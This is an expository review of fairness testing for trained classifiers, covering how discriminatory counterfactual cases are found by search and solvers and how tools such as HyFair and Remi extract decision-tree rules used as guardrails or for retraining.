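# Using rules that explain discriminatory failures to block or retrain trained classifiers

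## What counts as discrimination by a trained classifier, and how it is found

A trained classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "lend" and "refuse", using a formula fitted to past examples. Banks, employers and courts use such programs to make or support decisions about people, and the formula can depend on a person's sex or race even if nobody intended it to. Since about 2017, software engineers have built tools that search trained classifiers for such failures. In more recent work, researchers try to write short logical rules that describe the regions of the input space where the failures cluster, so that whoever runs the classifier can block its decisions there or retrain it.

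Suppose a 34-year-old woman applies for a $10,000 loan. She earns $42,000 a year and has $6,000 in savings, and the bank's classifier refuses her. A tester submits the same application with "male" in place of "female", and the classifier approves it. Sex is a protected attribute here, a feature that should not change the decision. The two applications form a counterfactual pair, and each is a discriminatory case, an input whose decision changes when only its protected attributes change. (Many papers write "individual discriminatory instance", or ID or IDI for short.) In the notation of *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an input x is discriminatory for a classifier D if some input x′ has the same non-protected features as x but differs in at least one protected attribute, and D(x) ≠ D(x′).

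Running this test doesn't require knowing whether the woman would have repaid. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, stress that because the only criterion is that the two outputs agree, a program can both generate the tests and check the results. However, the test doesn't measure whether the decisions are good, so a classifier that refuses everybody passes it.

Changing one field can also produce a contradictory record. If the applicant's file lists him as a "husband", the female copy should list a "wife". *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the features that depend on a protected attribute change along with it, and its tool, Remi, works with the resulting counterfactual pairs. This choice can determine whether a program counts as discriminatory. The paper borrows a toy hiring program that uses only the rank of an applicant's college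 (a low number is good) and years of experience. It hires if the rank is 5 or better, or if experience minus rank exceeds −5. Ethnicity does not enter the formula, but in the simulated population one ethnic group attends colleges ranked five places lower. An applicant with 13 years of experience from a college ranked 16 gets the job, since 13 − 16 = −3. The counterpart from the other group comes from a college ranked 21, scores −8 and is rejected. The program has no discriminatory cases when only ethnicity is changed, but *Fairness Invariants* reports 2,250 among 30,000 simulated applicants when college rank changes with it.

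### Individual and group fairness

A classifier without discriminatory cases satisfies individual fairness, at least in the narrow sense used in the testing literature. The general idea is that similar people should receive similar treatment. Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022), in *Software Fairness*, write it as |f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ τ, where a and a′ are similar individuals and τ is a tolerance. Group fairness instead requires the favourable outcome to be equally probable in each group.

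A classifier can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a bank might have 100 male and 100 female applicants, with high savings in half of each group. If it lends only to men with high savings and women with low savings, both groups get loans at a rate of 50%, so the bank satisfies group fairness. Yet changing only the sex on any of the 200 applications would reverse the decision. A second bank lends to anyone with high savings, regardless of sex, so it has no discriminatory cases. But if 60 of its 100 male applicants and 30 of its 100 female applicants have high savings, the two groups' loan rates differ by 30 percentage points.

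The second bank's gap arises because savings and sex are correlated among its customers. Galhotra and colleagues prove that if every possible application counts once, whether or not such an applicant exists, the gap between groups cannot exceed the share of discriminatory cases, but this guarantee does not hold for real populations. Their tests also suggest that software designed to avoid discrimination can still discriminate. Of the 20 pieces of decision software they examined, 12 came from earlier research on avoiding discrimination. Techniques from that research still failed in many situations, at worst discriminating on 98% of a part of the input space.

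### How severe a case is: k-discrimination

Search tools can produce hundreds of thousands of flipped decisions, but a decision either flips or it doesn't, so the flips alone can't be used to rank them. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces HyFair, a tool for ranking them that uses the score between 0 and 1 that a classifier computes before it assigns a class. HyFair makes copies of one input that vary only in protected attributes, divides the range of scores into bands 0.05 wide, and counts the bands that contain at least one copy's score. That count is k, and the model is called k-discriminant at that input.

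For example, combining two sexes with three racial categories gives six versions of one loan applicant. If their scores are 0.31, 0.33, 0.42, 0.44, 0.58 and 0.71, the first two fall in the band from 0.30 to 0.35, the next two fall in the band from 0.40 to 0.45, and the last two fall in separate bands, so k is 4. There are 20 bands of width 0.05, so k can never be worse than 20.

HyFair can record discrimination when the decision stays the same, and record none when the decision flips. Suppose a bank lends at a score of 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.05. If the two copies of an applicant score 0.10 and 0.20, HyFair records discrimination, although the bank refuses both. If they score 0.49 and 0.51, HyFair records none, although only one copy gets the loan. Counts of discriminatory cases from different papers therefore don't always measure the same thing.

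Using k makes it possible to find the worst cases. On one network that predicts income, HyFair's search found an average of 2,245 discriminatory cases, of which fewer than four reached the maximum k of 19. Akash and colleagues also describe a loan scenario with k = 10, in which ten applicants with nearly identical credit scores, incomes and debt ratios received widely different probabilities of approval. Comparing only two applicants at a time would have revealed a violation but not its extent.

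### Finding cases by search

Testing a classifier on every possible input is impractical. The number of possible inputs ranges from about 9 million to about 4 quadrillion across the datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025).

Themis, a tool by Galhotra and colleagues, uses random sampling to estimate how common discrimination is over the whole input space. It draws an input at random, runs the classifier on it, then runs the copies with other protected values until one gets a different output or none are left. It tracks the share p of sampled inputs for which the output changed, and stops when the margin of error, z·√(p(1 − p)/r) after r samples, falls below a limit that the user sets (z depends on the desired confidence). If 13% of 1,000 random inputs are discriminatory, the margin at 95% confidence is about two percentage points. Random sampling is a slow way to collect discriminatory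 inputs when they are rare.

ADF and its successor EIDIG search for discriminatory cases using the gradient of a neural network, which measures how much the output would change if each input feature changed slightly. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) presents ADF as a two-phase search, global then local, and Wang and colleagues describe EIDIG's version step by step. The global phase groups the training data into clusters and takes starting points from each in turn. If a starting point is not already discriminatory, the tool compares it with copies that differ only in their protected values and picks the copy whose output differs most from the original's. It then shifts the non-protected features of both together towards the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to the other, aiming for one to cross before the other.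 The local phase starts from each case found and slightly changes features that barely affect the output, since this will probably leave the discrimination in place. EIDIG saves time by reusing gradient information from earlier steps. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, each search took up to 1,000 starting points and made 1,000 local attempts around every case found in the global phase.

Computing gradients normally requires access to the network's internals. MAFT, Wang and colleagues' tool, estimates them from outputs alone by changing one feature at a time, and finds about as many cases as EIDIG. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) introduced ExpGA, which also needs no internal access. ExpGA uses explanations of individual decisions to choose promising starting inputs, then applies a genetic algorithm that recombines and mutates them and keeps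 the results that come closest to a flip.

LIMI, introduced in *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is designed to keep its tests close to real data. It first trains a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to turn random vectors into records resembling the real ones. It then runs the classifier on many of these records and fits a flat boundary, in the space of the random vectors, between those that produce accepted records and those that produce rejected ones. LIMI moves new vectors onto that boundary in a single step, then tests points there and on either side. Compared with six earlier tools, it generated on average 9.4 times as many cases, and these resembled the original data about 20% more closely on the statistical measures chosen for the paper.

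All of these tools except Themis focus their search on inputs where they are likely to find discrimination. Their totals therefore show that a classifier fails often in the places searched, but are poor estimates of how many applicants it would treat unfairly.

### Finding cases by solver

Failing to find a counterfactual pair with different decisions does not prove that none exists. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses a constraint solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has any solution. The solver takes two copies of the same network and looks for two inputs that agree on all non-protected features, differ on the protected attribute, and produce outputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Any solution is a counterfactual pair with different decisions. If the solver shows that there is no solution, the network is individually fair over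 the whole domain. The solver can also run out of time before it establishes either result.

Without further help, the solver usually runs out of time. Each hidden neuron of these networks either passes on a weighted sum or outputs zero, and the solver has to consider both possibilities, so n neurons give up to 2ⁿ branches. Given 30 hours per network, the solver alone settled one network out of 25. Fairify divides the input space into boxes, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Inside a small box many neurons always output zero, so Fairify can delete them without changing any decision there. It found discriminatory cases in 19 of the 25 networks within half an hour each, and in three more with a longer limit and smaller boxes. The other three stayed unresolved, so it certified none of the 25 as fair.

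Fairify did certify individual boxes. For one network that predicts responses to a bank's marketing, the solver found discriminatory cases in 27 boxes and proved that 108 others contain none. Such results already show roughly where a classifier fails, but they are often very incomplete. On the income networks, Fairify got through less than 5% of the boxes in the half hour.

HyFair also starts by using a solver, in this case to look for the pair with the largest difference in score. It then searches randomly around that pair for a higher k. It found more cases than Fairify on 17 of 20 networks, but its certificates should be treated with caution. Akash and colleagues treat two of the marketing networks as certified fair, but Fairify finds cases in both in their own comparison. In one of these networks, the cases reach an average k of about 5, so at least that certificate must be wrong. A solver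 that reaches its time limit without finding a case has not shown that none exists.

### Cases that describe impossible people

Most of these tools vary each feature within its own permitted range without checking whether the combination occurs. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a loan to a 10-year-old. One of Biswas and Rajan's printed counterexample pairs, from the box mentioned above, appears to describe an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week. Changing the protected attribute can itself create an implausible combination, as with the female husband. Akash and colleagues admit that HyFair may produce "unrealistic or imaginary" counterfactuals, which they limit with a few rules of thumb. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists false positives from altered sensitive attributes among the field's open difficulties.

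Unrealistic test cases show that the classifier's formula depends on sex or race somewhere, and Galhotra and colleagues warn that a test restricted to realistic inputs may hide discrimination. Keeping these cases seems right when the aim is to find out whether a classifier is free of dependence on sex. They are a less convincing guide to harm. A bank that wants to know which of its applicants are at risk learns little from how the classifier treats 10-year-olds, and a rule that describes a cluster of impossible people may not protect any real applicants.

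### The datasets

Nearly all the evidence on rules and their uses comes from three public datasets. Adult Census holds 48,842 records from the 1994 United States census, of which Biswas and Rajan use 32,561. Classifiers trained on it predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and its protected attributes are sex, race and age. Bank Marketing holds records of 45,211 contacts with clients of a Portuguese bank between 2008 and 2010. Classifiers trained on it predict whether a client will take out a term deposit, and testers usually consider only age as a protected attribute.

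The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial program that scores defendants for the risk that they will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published the data in 2016, with records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The usual task is to predict whether a person will commit a new offence within two years. ProPublica found that the program wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. This is a difference between groups, and it does not by itself show that changing one defendant's race would change the score.

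None of the three contains an actual lending or hiring decision. Researchers treat "earns more than $50,000" as the favourable outcome and use it as a substitute for such a decision. The income data are now more than thirty years old.

Once testers have collected discriminatory cases, a decision tree can provide a short rule that describes where they concentrate, such as "savings under $8,000 and income between $35,000 and $45,000". The bank can then send applications that match the rule to a person instead of deciding them automatically. It can also give the cases behind the rule corrected labels, add them to the training data and retrain the classifier.

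## How rules are extracted from clusters of discriminatory cases

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions about single features, such as "Is income above $35,000?" The answers lead each case to an endpoint, called a leaf, which carries a label. Every path from the top of the tree to a leaf is therefore a list of conditions joined by "and", which can serve as an explanation predicate. HyFair and Remi both obtain their rules this way, but they train their trees on different inputs and labels.

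### HyFair: rules around the most severe cases

HyFair starts from the cases with the highest k its search has found. To see how far the problem extends beyond a single record, it makes 5,000 neighbours by slightly changing these cases, then queries the network to find k for each neighbour. It labels the neighbours with the top 5% of k values "high" and the rest "low", and fits a decision tree that predicts this label from the non-protected features. Akash and colleagues treat each path to a "high" leaf as a candidate predicate.

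The 5% cut-off depends on the neighbourhood. If nearly all the neighbours have a k of 12 or more, those at 12 still count as "low", even though the network treats them very unevenly. A tree trained on such labels separates the worst inputs from less bad ones, so the network still treats people unevenly in the leaves marked "low".

HyFair therefore puts each candidate path through a negation test. It samples inputs that break the path's conditions, queries the network on them, and keeps the path only if

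mean k inside the path − mean k outside it ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold set in advance. If mean k is 16 inside and 5 outside, the fall is 11, and the path survives when δ is 8 but not when δ is 12. Akash and colleagues list the settings of their experiments but give no value for δ, so it is unclear how strict the test was.

An input fails a rule if it fails any one of the rule's conditions. The test can therefore show that a region is worse than its surroundings, but not which conditions make it worse. A rule with three useful conditions and one irrelevant one will usually pass.

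For the income network AC2, Akash and colleagues print a predicate with these conditions:

- the person works between 39 and 64 hours a week;
- the person is not married to a civilian spouse;
- the person works in the private sector, for the federal government, or as self-employed;
- the person's native country is the United States, Cambodia, England, Puerto Rico, Canada or Germany;
- the person's capital gains are at most $11,000.

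The rule is short enough to read, but it is hard to see what its six countries, which include Cambodia and Germany, have in common. They are the first six countries listed in the census dataset's documentation, and the rule's work classes are also the first ones listed, so the tree probably split numerical codes at a convenient point. The rule also depends on marital status and native country. The paper treats both as non-protected features, although US credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status or national origin.

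### HyFair compared with LIME

Akash and colleagues compare these rules with LIME, a widely used method for explaining a single prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which samples inputs around the one being explained and records the classifier's output on each. It weights each sample by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the sample's distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. It then fits a linear formula that uses only a few features, and the features with the largest coefficients form the explanation. HyFair's figure of 5,000 neighbours comes from LIME.

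LIME explains why a single input received its score. Akash and colleagues needed to explain why copies of an input received different scores, so they adapted LIME by running it on the copies of a severe case and collecting the common features among the top three in each explanation. They then changed those features one at a time and measured how far k fell. For HyFair's rules, they measured how much lower mean k was for inputs that break the conditions than for inputs that satisfy them. They also estimated the volume of input space that each explanation covers, which is always 1 for LIME.

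The comparison covers 18 networks. These five show the range of results:

| Network | LIME: features | LIME: k before and after | HyFair: conditions | HyFair: mean k inside and outside | HyFair: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC2 (income) | 6 | 19 → 9.9 | 7 | 11.7 → 2.5 | 15.4 |
| AC7 (income) | 13 | 17 → 12 | 3 | 17.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AC10 (income) | 5 | 17 → 7.9 | 3 | 17.0 → 10.0 | 2,590.5 |
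| AC12 (income) | 6 | 20 → 10.8 | 4 | 19.0 → 1.8 | 702.9 |
| BM2 (marketing) | 4 | 9 → 5.3 | 8 | 5.2 → 1.2 | 19.1 |

HyFair does best on AC12, where breaking a rule of four conditions lowers mean k from 19.0 to 1.8. The network's score depends heavily on protected attributes in the region the rule describes and hardly at all elsewhere. HyFair lowers k more than LIME on 14 of the 18 networks, but three of those wins are by 0.1 and a fourth, on the marketing network BM6, is doubtful. The paper gives LIME's fall there as 2.0, but k went from 8 to 3.0, a fall of 5.0, which would beat HyFair's 4.2.

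The comparison also favours HyFair, because it scores paths by their fall in k after HyFair has already discarded those with too small a fall. LIME's features were not filtered this way. LIME is also a shaky baseline, since *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds several sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME's linear formula.

Akash and colleagues report results in which HyFair's rules are longer than LIME's on ten of the 18 networks, including all six marketing networks, and shorter on seven. On four networks, HyFair's rules cover a volume of 1, the same as LIME's. These results contradict the paper's claim that HyFair needs a longer explanation in very few cases and covers a larger volume in all of them. On AC7, one of those four networks, HyFair's rule separates severe from harmless inputs perfectly but describes little more than the case it started from. The rule for AC10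 covers a large region, but mean k outside it is still 10, so the network must also discriminate heavily there.

### Remi: rules from labelled pairs

HyFair describes the regions around a few extreme cases, whereas Remi fits one decision tree to all the counterfactual pairs collected for a classifier. Remi labels a pair "treated alike" if the classifier gives both members the same decision and "treated differently" otherwise. In the notation of Akash and colleagues, L(x, x′) = + if f(x) = f(x′), and L(x, x′) = − otherwise. AFT, an earlier testing tool, also fits a decision tree, but to the classifier's decisions. Each path in AFT's tree therefore describes which applicants get a loan, not which applicants would get a different decision if their sex were changed.

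The idea comes from program verification. To prove that a loop in a program is correct, engineers look for an invariant, a condition that stays true every time the loop runs. Some tools learn the invariant with a decision tree, using pairs of program states. Each pair has a one-way constraint, which requires the second state to satisfy the condition if the first does. Remi's constraint applies in both directions, so if either member of a pair gets the loan, the other must get it too.

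Suppose a bank has ten applicants and runs its classifier on each application twice, once as filed and once with the sex changed:

| Applicant | Income | Savings | As filed | Sex changed | Pair label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $42,000 | $6,000 | refuse | lend | differently |
| 2 | $36,000 | $3,000 | lend | refuse | differently |
| 3 | $40,000 | $5,000 | refuse | lend | differently |
| 4 | $50,000 | $7,000 | lend | refuse | differently |
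| 5 | $28,000 | $2,000 | refuse | refuse | alike |
| 6 | $31,000 | $6,000 | refuse | refuse | alike |
| 7 | $38,000 | $12,000 | lend | lend | alike |
| 8 | $41,000 | $15,000 | lend | lend | alike |
| 9 | $46,000 | $10,000 | lend | lend | alike |
| 10 | $44,000 | $20,000 | refuse | lend | differently |

The tree-fitting algorithm looks for cuts that leave each side as uniform as possible. A common measure of how mixed a group is, called impurity, is

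H = −p₊ log p₊ − p₋ log p₋,

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of pairs treated alike and differently. With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 for an even mix and 0 for a uniform group. The ten pairs start at 1, since five carry each label. Of all possible cuts on income or savings, the best is income at $33,500, halfway between applicants 6 and 2. Both pairs below the cut are treated alike, and five of the eight above it are treated differently, so the average impurity falls to 0.76. The best cut among those eight is savings at $8,500. The four pairs below it are all treated differently, and of the four above it only one is. The average impurity is now 0.32.

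If the tree stops there, it has one leaf for discriminatory cases, and the path to it gives the rule "income above $33,500 and savings of at most $8,500". Remi scores such a rule with two measures:

rule precision = TP / (TP + FP)

coverage = TP / (all known discriminatory cases)

TP is the number of discriminatory cases that satisfy the rule, and FP is the number of other cases that do. Akash and colleagues call rule precision "confidence". The bank's rule captures applicants 1 to 4, so its precision is 4/4, or 100%. It misses applicant 10, so its coverage is 4/5, or 80%. Suppose an eleventh applicant earns $43,000, has savings of $4,000, and is refused whichever sex is entered. This applicant also satisfies the rule, so precision drops to 80%, and a guardrail would produce a false block. The bank could raise coverage to 100% with one more cut, at savings of $17,500, but that would add a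 rule that describes only applicant 10.

Remi calculates a rule's precision on the same pairs it used to fit the tree, so a leaf with a handful of cases can reach 100% just because the algorithm kept splitting until it had isolated them. For neural networks, the set also contains thousands of cases from search tools, which can make precision much higher than it would be among a bank's real applicants. Suppose 100 real applicants fall in some region and 10 of them are discriminatory cases. If a search tool adds 900 more discriminatory cases there, the rule's precision is 910 out of 1,000, or 91%, but only 10% of the real applicants it blocks are discriminatory cases.

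### Three ways to lay out the pairs

Remi can present the pairs to the tree in three layouts. With "no extension" (DCNE), each pair becomes one row that holds the original applicant's features and the pair's label, as in the example above. With "vertical extension" (DCVE), both members become rows of their own with the same label, which doubles the dataset. With "horizontal extension" (DCHE), each pair again becomes one row, but the row also holds the counterpart's value for every feature that differs. Written out, the horizontal row is

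h(x, x′) = (v₁, …, v_C, m₁v₁′, …, m_Cv_C′),

where vₖ and vₖ′ are the two values of feature k, C is the number of features, and mₖ is 1 if the values differ and 0 if they agree.

The choice of layout would make no difference for the bank's ten applicants. Akash and colleagues describe the tree as working with non-protected features, and changing an applicant's sex does not change income or savings. The layouts matter when other features change along with the protected one, as with "husband" and "wife" or the college rank in the hiring program described earlier. On two variants of that program, rules from the horizontal layout have only three conditions each, while those from the layout without extension average more than eight. On the original hiring program, the vertical layout produces a tree 30 levels deep, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, and is slightly less precise.

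The short horizontal rules include conditions on the counterpart's features, so a bank has to construct the counterpart of every applicant before it can apply them. Once it has the counterpart, it could instead run the classifier on both versions and compare the decisions. Rules from the layout without extension need only the application itself. Akash and colleagues use this layout to extract rules from neural networks, where they often cannot check whether a counterpart is realistic.

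### Boxes and causes

Each condition in these trees compares one feature with a fixed value, so a path always marks off a box in the input space. Many discriminatory regions are not boxes. The hiring program, with its cut-off of −5 and its five-place gap in college rank between ethnic groups, is an example. For applicants from the group with the better-ranked colleges whose own college rank is above 5, switching ethnicity flips the decision exactly when

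−5 < experience − rank ≤ 0.

On a chart of experience against rank, this region is a diagonal strip. A tree of this kind cannot compare two features, so it has to fill the strip with many small boxes. Remi needs more than 90 rules for this program. The box with the most cases covers ranks 14.6 to 17.25 and about 12.0 to 14.8 years of experience, so its corners extend only slightly outside the strip. However, it contains just 13% of the cases. Wherever a box extends outside the strip, a guardrail blocks people whom the program treats alike.

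Boxes can also extend into places where there are no data. The bank's rule has no upper limit on income, so it covers an applicant who earns $200,000 and has savings of $5,000, although none of the ten pairs included a similar applicant. Akash and colleagues note that the rules will also miss any region that the search for cases never reached. Text has no columns to cut, so researchers write the predicates for text classifiers in words.

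A condition in a rule need not be a cause of the discrimination. A tree uses whichever feature separates the labels best, even one that the classifier ignores. For instance, if customers with low savings also tend to have new accounts, the tree could pick account age even though the classifier's decision depends only on savings and sex. The rule would still work as a guardrail as long as the two features stay correlated, but it would be a poor guide to repair, since removing account age from the classifier would change nothing. The HyFair paper presents the negation test as a way to understand the "causal influence" of a predicate, but also acknowledges that decision trees may not show causal relationships. This caveat fits the test better, since the test compares regions and never changes one feature while holding the others fixed.

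### Can a person read the rules?

On the 12 income networks, Remi extracts 430 to 500 rules per network from cases found by ExpGA. The rules average 14 to 18 conditions each, for a total of roughly 6,300 to 8,400 conditions per network. They capture 41% to 84% of the known cases, with an average precision of 0.83 to 0.88. Akash and colleagues let each tree grow to 1,000 leaves, so nearly half of the permitted leaves become rules. The number of rules probably depends as much on this limit as on the classifier.

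On many networks, a single rule captures most of the cases that all the rules together capture. The best rule for each network has two to nine conditions, a precision of at least 0.99, and a coverage of 10% to 70%. On AC4, a rule with two conditions captures 58% of the cases. The other 435 rules together add 12 percentage points, or about seven cases each, and some of them may describe little more than chance groupings. Reading only the best rule would therefore reveal a good deal about AC4 but little about AC9, where the best rule captures 10% of the cases and all 449 rules capture only 41%.

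The rules could also be shorter than these averages suggest. A path often tests the same feature several times, so "income above $20,000", "income above $30,000" and "income above $33,500" can shrink to the last. In the hiring program, the path to the largest box has 16 conditions, which Akash and colleagues simplify to seven bounds. If a tree first splits on income at $40,000 and then labels low savings "treated differently" on both sides, each of those paths also includes an income condition that has no effect on the label. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that such redundancy is almost universal, even in trees optimised to be small, and gives fast algorithms that remove it. These algorithms would leave the tree's predictions unchanged, but they could not merge hundreds of separate boxes into a few.

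Experiments with people have used far smaller sets of rules. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave participants rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Each extra line added about one second to response time, and people rated longer sets as harder to use, but length had no significant effect on accuracy. Some questions asked whether an answer would change if one observation changed, which is close to what a reader of discrimination rules has to work out. These took 14 to 21 seconds longer than questions that asked for a prediction, and people got them wrong more often.

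At one second per line, checking one applicant against 450 rules would take more than seven minutes. That is an optimistic guess, since Remi's rules are much longer than the lines in the experiment. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) states that reasoning about a model's logic becomes "extremely hard" as the number of rules or conditions grows. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing LIME, that no user can reasonably be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds of features contribute.

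People do not necessarily distrust long rules. In a crowdsourced experiment in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), participants chose the more plausible rule from each pair. They preferred longer rules on two of the four datasets and did not find them less plausible on the other two. A reviewer might therefore find a rule with 16 conditions convincing without understanding it.

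A complete list of Remi's rules for a neural network is thus closer to a second program than to an explanation. A computer can still enforce the list, which reduces the number of discriminatory decisions. Someone reviewing a single blocked application only has to read the one rule that the applicant satisfies, because the paths of a tree never overlap. That rule still has 14 to 18 conditions on average, with no indication of which ones matter.

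## Tests on programs whose discriminatory logic is known

A rule extracted from a neural network is hard to check because nobody knows why the network really treats two people differently. With a short hand-written program, anyone can work out from the code which inputs get a different decision when a protected attribute changes, then compare them with the extracted rule. Akash and colleagues tested Remi on six such programs before applying it to neural networks.

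Three of the programs, PG1, PG3 and PG4, make hiring decisions about 30,000 simulated applicants, with ethnicity as the protected attribute. PG1 is the program described earlier, which Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) wrote for *Fairness as a Program Property* to show how software could prove a program fair or unfair. PG3 comes from research on repairing unfair decision trees, and PG4 is its supposedly repaired version.

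The other three programs predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and run on 6,908 records from the COMPAS data. PG2 is a list of if-then rules with sex as the protected attribute. PG5 and PG6 add up points for features such as age and prior arrests, and age is the protected attribute in both.

Each program has only four or five features. Akash and colleagues gave every person in the data a counterpart from the other group and ran the program on both, so they didn't need a search tool to find discriminatory cases.

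### PG1: a cause that runs through college rank

PG1's population code draws three numbers for each applicant from normal distributions:

- an ethnicity score, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10;
- a college rank, with mean 25 and standard deviation 10;
- years of experience, with mean 10 and standard deviation 5.

Applicants with an ethnicity score above 10, about 16% of the total, form the protected group, and the code adds 5 to their college rank. The decision code then hires anyone with a rank of 5 or better, or with a score (experience minus rank) above −5.

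Let e be an applicant's experience and r the college rank before any addition. If r is above 5, the two decisions differ in the diagonal strip already described, where −5 < e − r ≤ 0. They also differ in a smaller region where r is between 0 and 5 and e is no greater than r. For example, an applicant with two years of experience from a college ranked 4 gets the job because of the college alone. After the addition, the counterpart's college is ranked 9, so the counterpart scores −7 and is rejected.

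Remi's best rule describes the box with the most cases along the strip. In full, it has these conditions:

- the applicant's college rank is above 14.6 and at most 17.25;
- the applicant has more than 11.99 and at most 14.84 years of experience;
- the counterpart's ethnicity score is above 10.5;
- the counterpart's college rank is above 17.85 and at most 22.95.

The rule therefore describes people who would lose the job if they belonged to the protected group. Its last condition is redundant, since adding 5 to a rank between 14.6 and 17.25 always gives a number in the stated range, but it helps a reader see that the decision changes because the college rank changes. The rule captures 301 of PG1's 2,250 discriminatory cases with a precision of 100%, and all 95 rules together capture about 2,234.

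Akash and colleagues describe Remi's best rule for PG1 as a very close match with the true cause. The rule locates the discrimination accurately and correctly connects ethnicity, college rank and the hiring decision, but it doesn't include the underlying formula, "experience minus rank". A reader would have to plot many of the 95 boxes to notice that they lie along a diagonal.

### PG2: a cause that fits in one box

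PG2 comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An algorithm produced this list of rules from data, and Rudin reports that it predicts arrests as accurately as the commercial COMPAS program. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

1. men aged 18 to 20;
2. otherwise, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
3. otherwise, anyone with more than three prior offences.

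Sex appears only in the first line, so changing it can only matter for people aged 18 to 20. A woman of that age with more than three prior offences still meets the third line, so the program predicts an arrest for either sex. The decision therefore changes with sex exactly when a person is aged 18 to 20 and has at most three prior offences.

Remi extracted the rule "age at most 20.5 and prior offences at most 3.5", which captures all 206 discriminatory cases and no others. The rule is also useful because it states the limit of three prior offences explicitly. Rudin's list does not mention that limit next to sex, so a reader has to combine the first and third lines to find it.

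Remi also does well on three of the other programs. On PG6, its rules capture all 2,216 cases, and one rule about age, prior offences and juvenile misdemeanours captures 62% of them. On PG3 and PG4, the horizontal layout, which includes the counterpart's features, produces a single rule with three conditions that captures every case. Without those features, the best rule has five conditions and captures 89% of the cases in each program.

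PG4 still has 582 discriminatory cases, compared with 968 in PG3, although it is meant to be the repaired version. An earlier paper by the team behind both programs, *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2020), suggests why. It describes a tool that repairs group fairness. The tool splits each path of a decision tree by protected group, then uses a solver to reverse the outcomes of some paths until the groups' success rates are close enough, for instance until neither is below 80% of the other. It can reverse a path for women and leave it unchanged for men, so a man and a woman with the same qualifications may then get different decisions.

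### The comparison with AFT

Akash and colleagues compared Remi's rules with those of AFT, the testing tool that Zhao, Toda and Kitamura presented in *Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis*. AFT's trees predict the program's decisions, not the pair labels. In the paper's tables, AFT finds no discriminatory cases on PG1, PG3 and PG4, 100 each on PG2 and PG6, and more than 1,000 on PG5. But the paper's text lists PG2 instead of PG3 among the programs where AFT finds none.

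AFT's trees predict the hiring decisions of PG1, PG3 and PG4 with 100% accuracy, so a tree can predict every decision correctly without revealing any discrimination. The labels are only part of the reason. In the sample output published with the tool's code, toda-lab's *AFT*, the two members of each pair differ only in the protected attribute and the decision. If AFT changes only ethnicity on PG1, no decision can flip, because the decision code does not use ethnicity. Its result of zero is then correct for the test it was built to perform. The same probably applies to PG3 and PG4, whose applicants come from the same population code.

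The comparison is also uneven in other ways. By default, AFT repeats its cycle of generating inputs and fitting trees for an hour, but Akash and colleagues stopped it after one cycle because Remi fits its tree only once. AFT also generates its own random inputs, so the 100 cases it found on PG2 are not a subset of the 206 that Remi captured. It found exactly 100 cases on each of PG2 and PG6 in all ten repetitions, which suggests that the count was capped.

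Akash and colleagues conclude that Remi outperforms AFT on five of the six programs (83%). Giving both tools the same counterfactual pairs would test the labels better. The current results on the hiring programs mostly show how much the outcome depends on letting college rank change with ethnicity.

### Guardrails on the six programs

Akash and colleagues then used the extracted rules as guardrails, withholding a decision whenever a person satisfied one of them. The last column of this table gives the block rate implied by the paper's counts:

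| Program | People | Discriminatory cases before | Cases left | False blocks | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG1 (hiring) | 30,000 | 2,250 | 2 | 2,670 | 16.4% |
| PG2 (recidivism) | 6,908 | 206 | 0 | 0 | 3.0% |
| PG3 (hiring) | 30,000 | 968 | 0 | 8 | 3.3% |
| PG4 (hiring) | 30,000 | 582 | 0 | 5 | 2.0% |
| PG5 (recidivism) | 6,908 | 3,286 | 1,338 | 1,567 | 50.9% |
| PG6 (recidivism) | 6,908 | 2,216 | 0 | 32 | 32.5% |

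The guardrail works almost perfectly on PG2, PG3 and PG4, where it removes every discriminatory decision and withholds few decisions overall. It is just as precise on PG6, but PG6 discriminates so often that somebody would have to decide a third of the cases by hand, so it would make more sense to rewrite the program.

The paper also reports that accuracy stays at 100% on all six programs with the guardrail in place. Accuracy is measured against each program's own decisions, and blocked people evidently do not count as errors, so this result does not show that the guardrail is harmless.

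As an alternative to the guardrail, Akash and colleagues tried replacing each program with a decision tree trained on data that included the discriminatory cases. The number of discriminatory cases rose to 2,430 on PG1, fell to 2,895 on PG5, and stayed the same on the other four. On those four, the tree matched the program's decisions with 100% accuracy, so it apparently learned the discrimination too.

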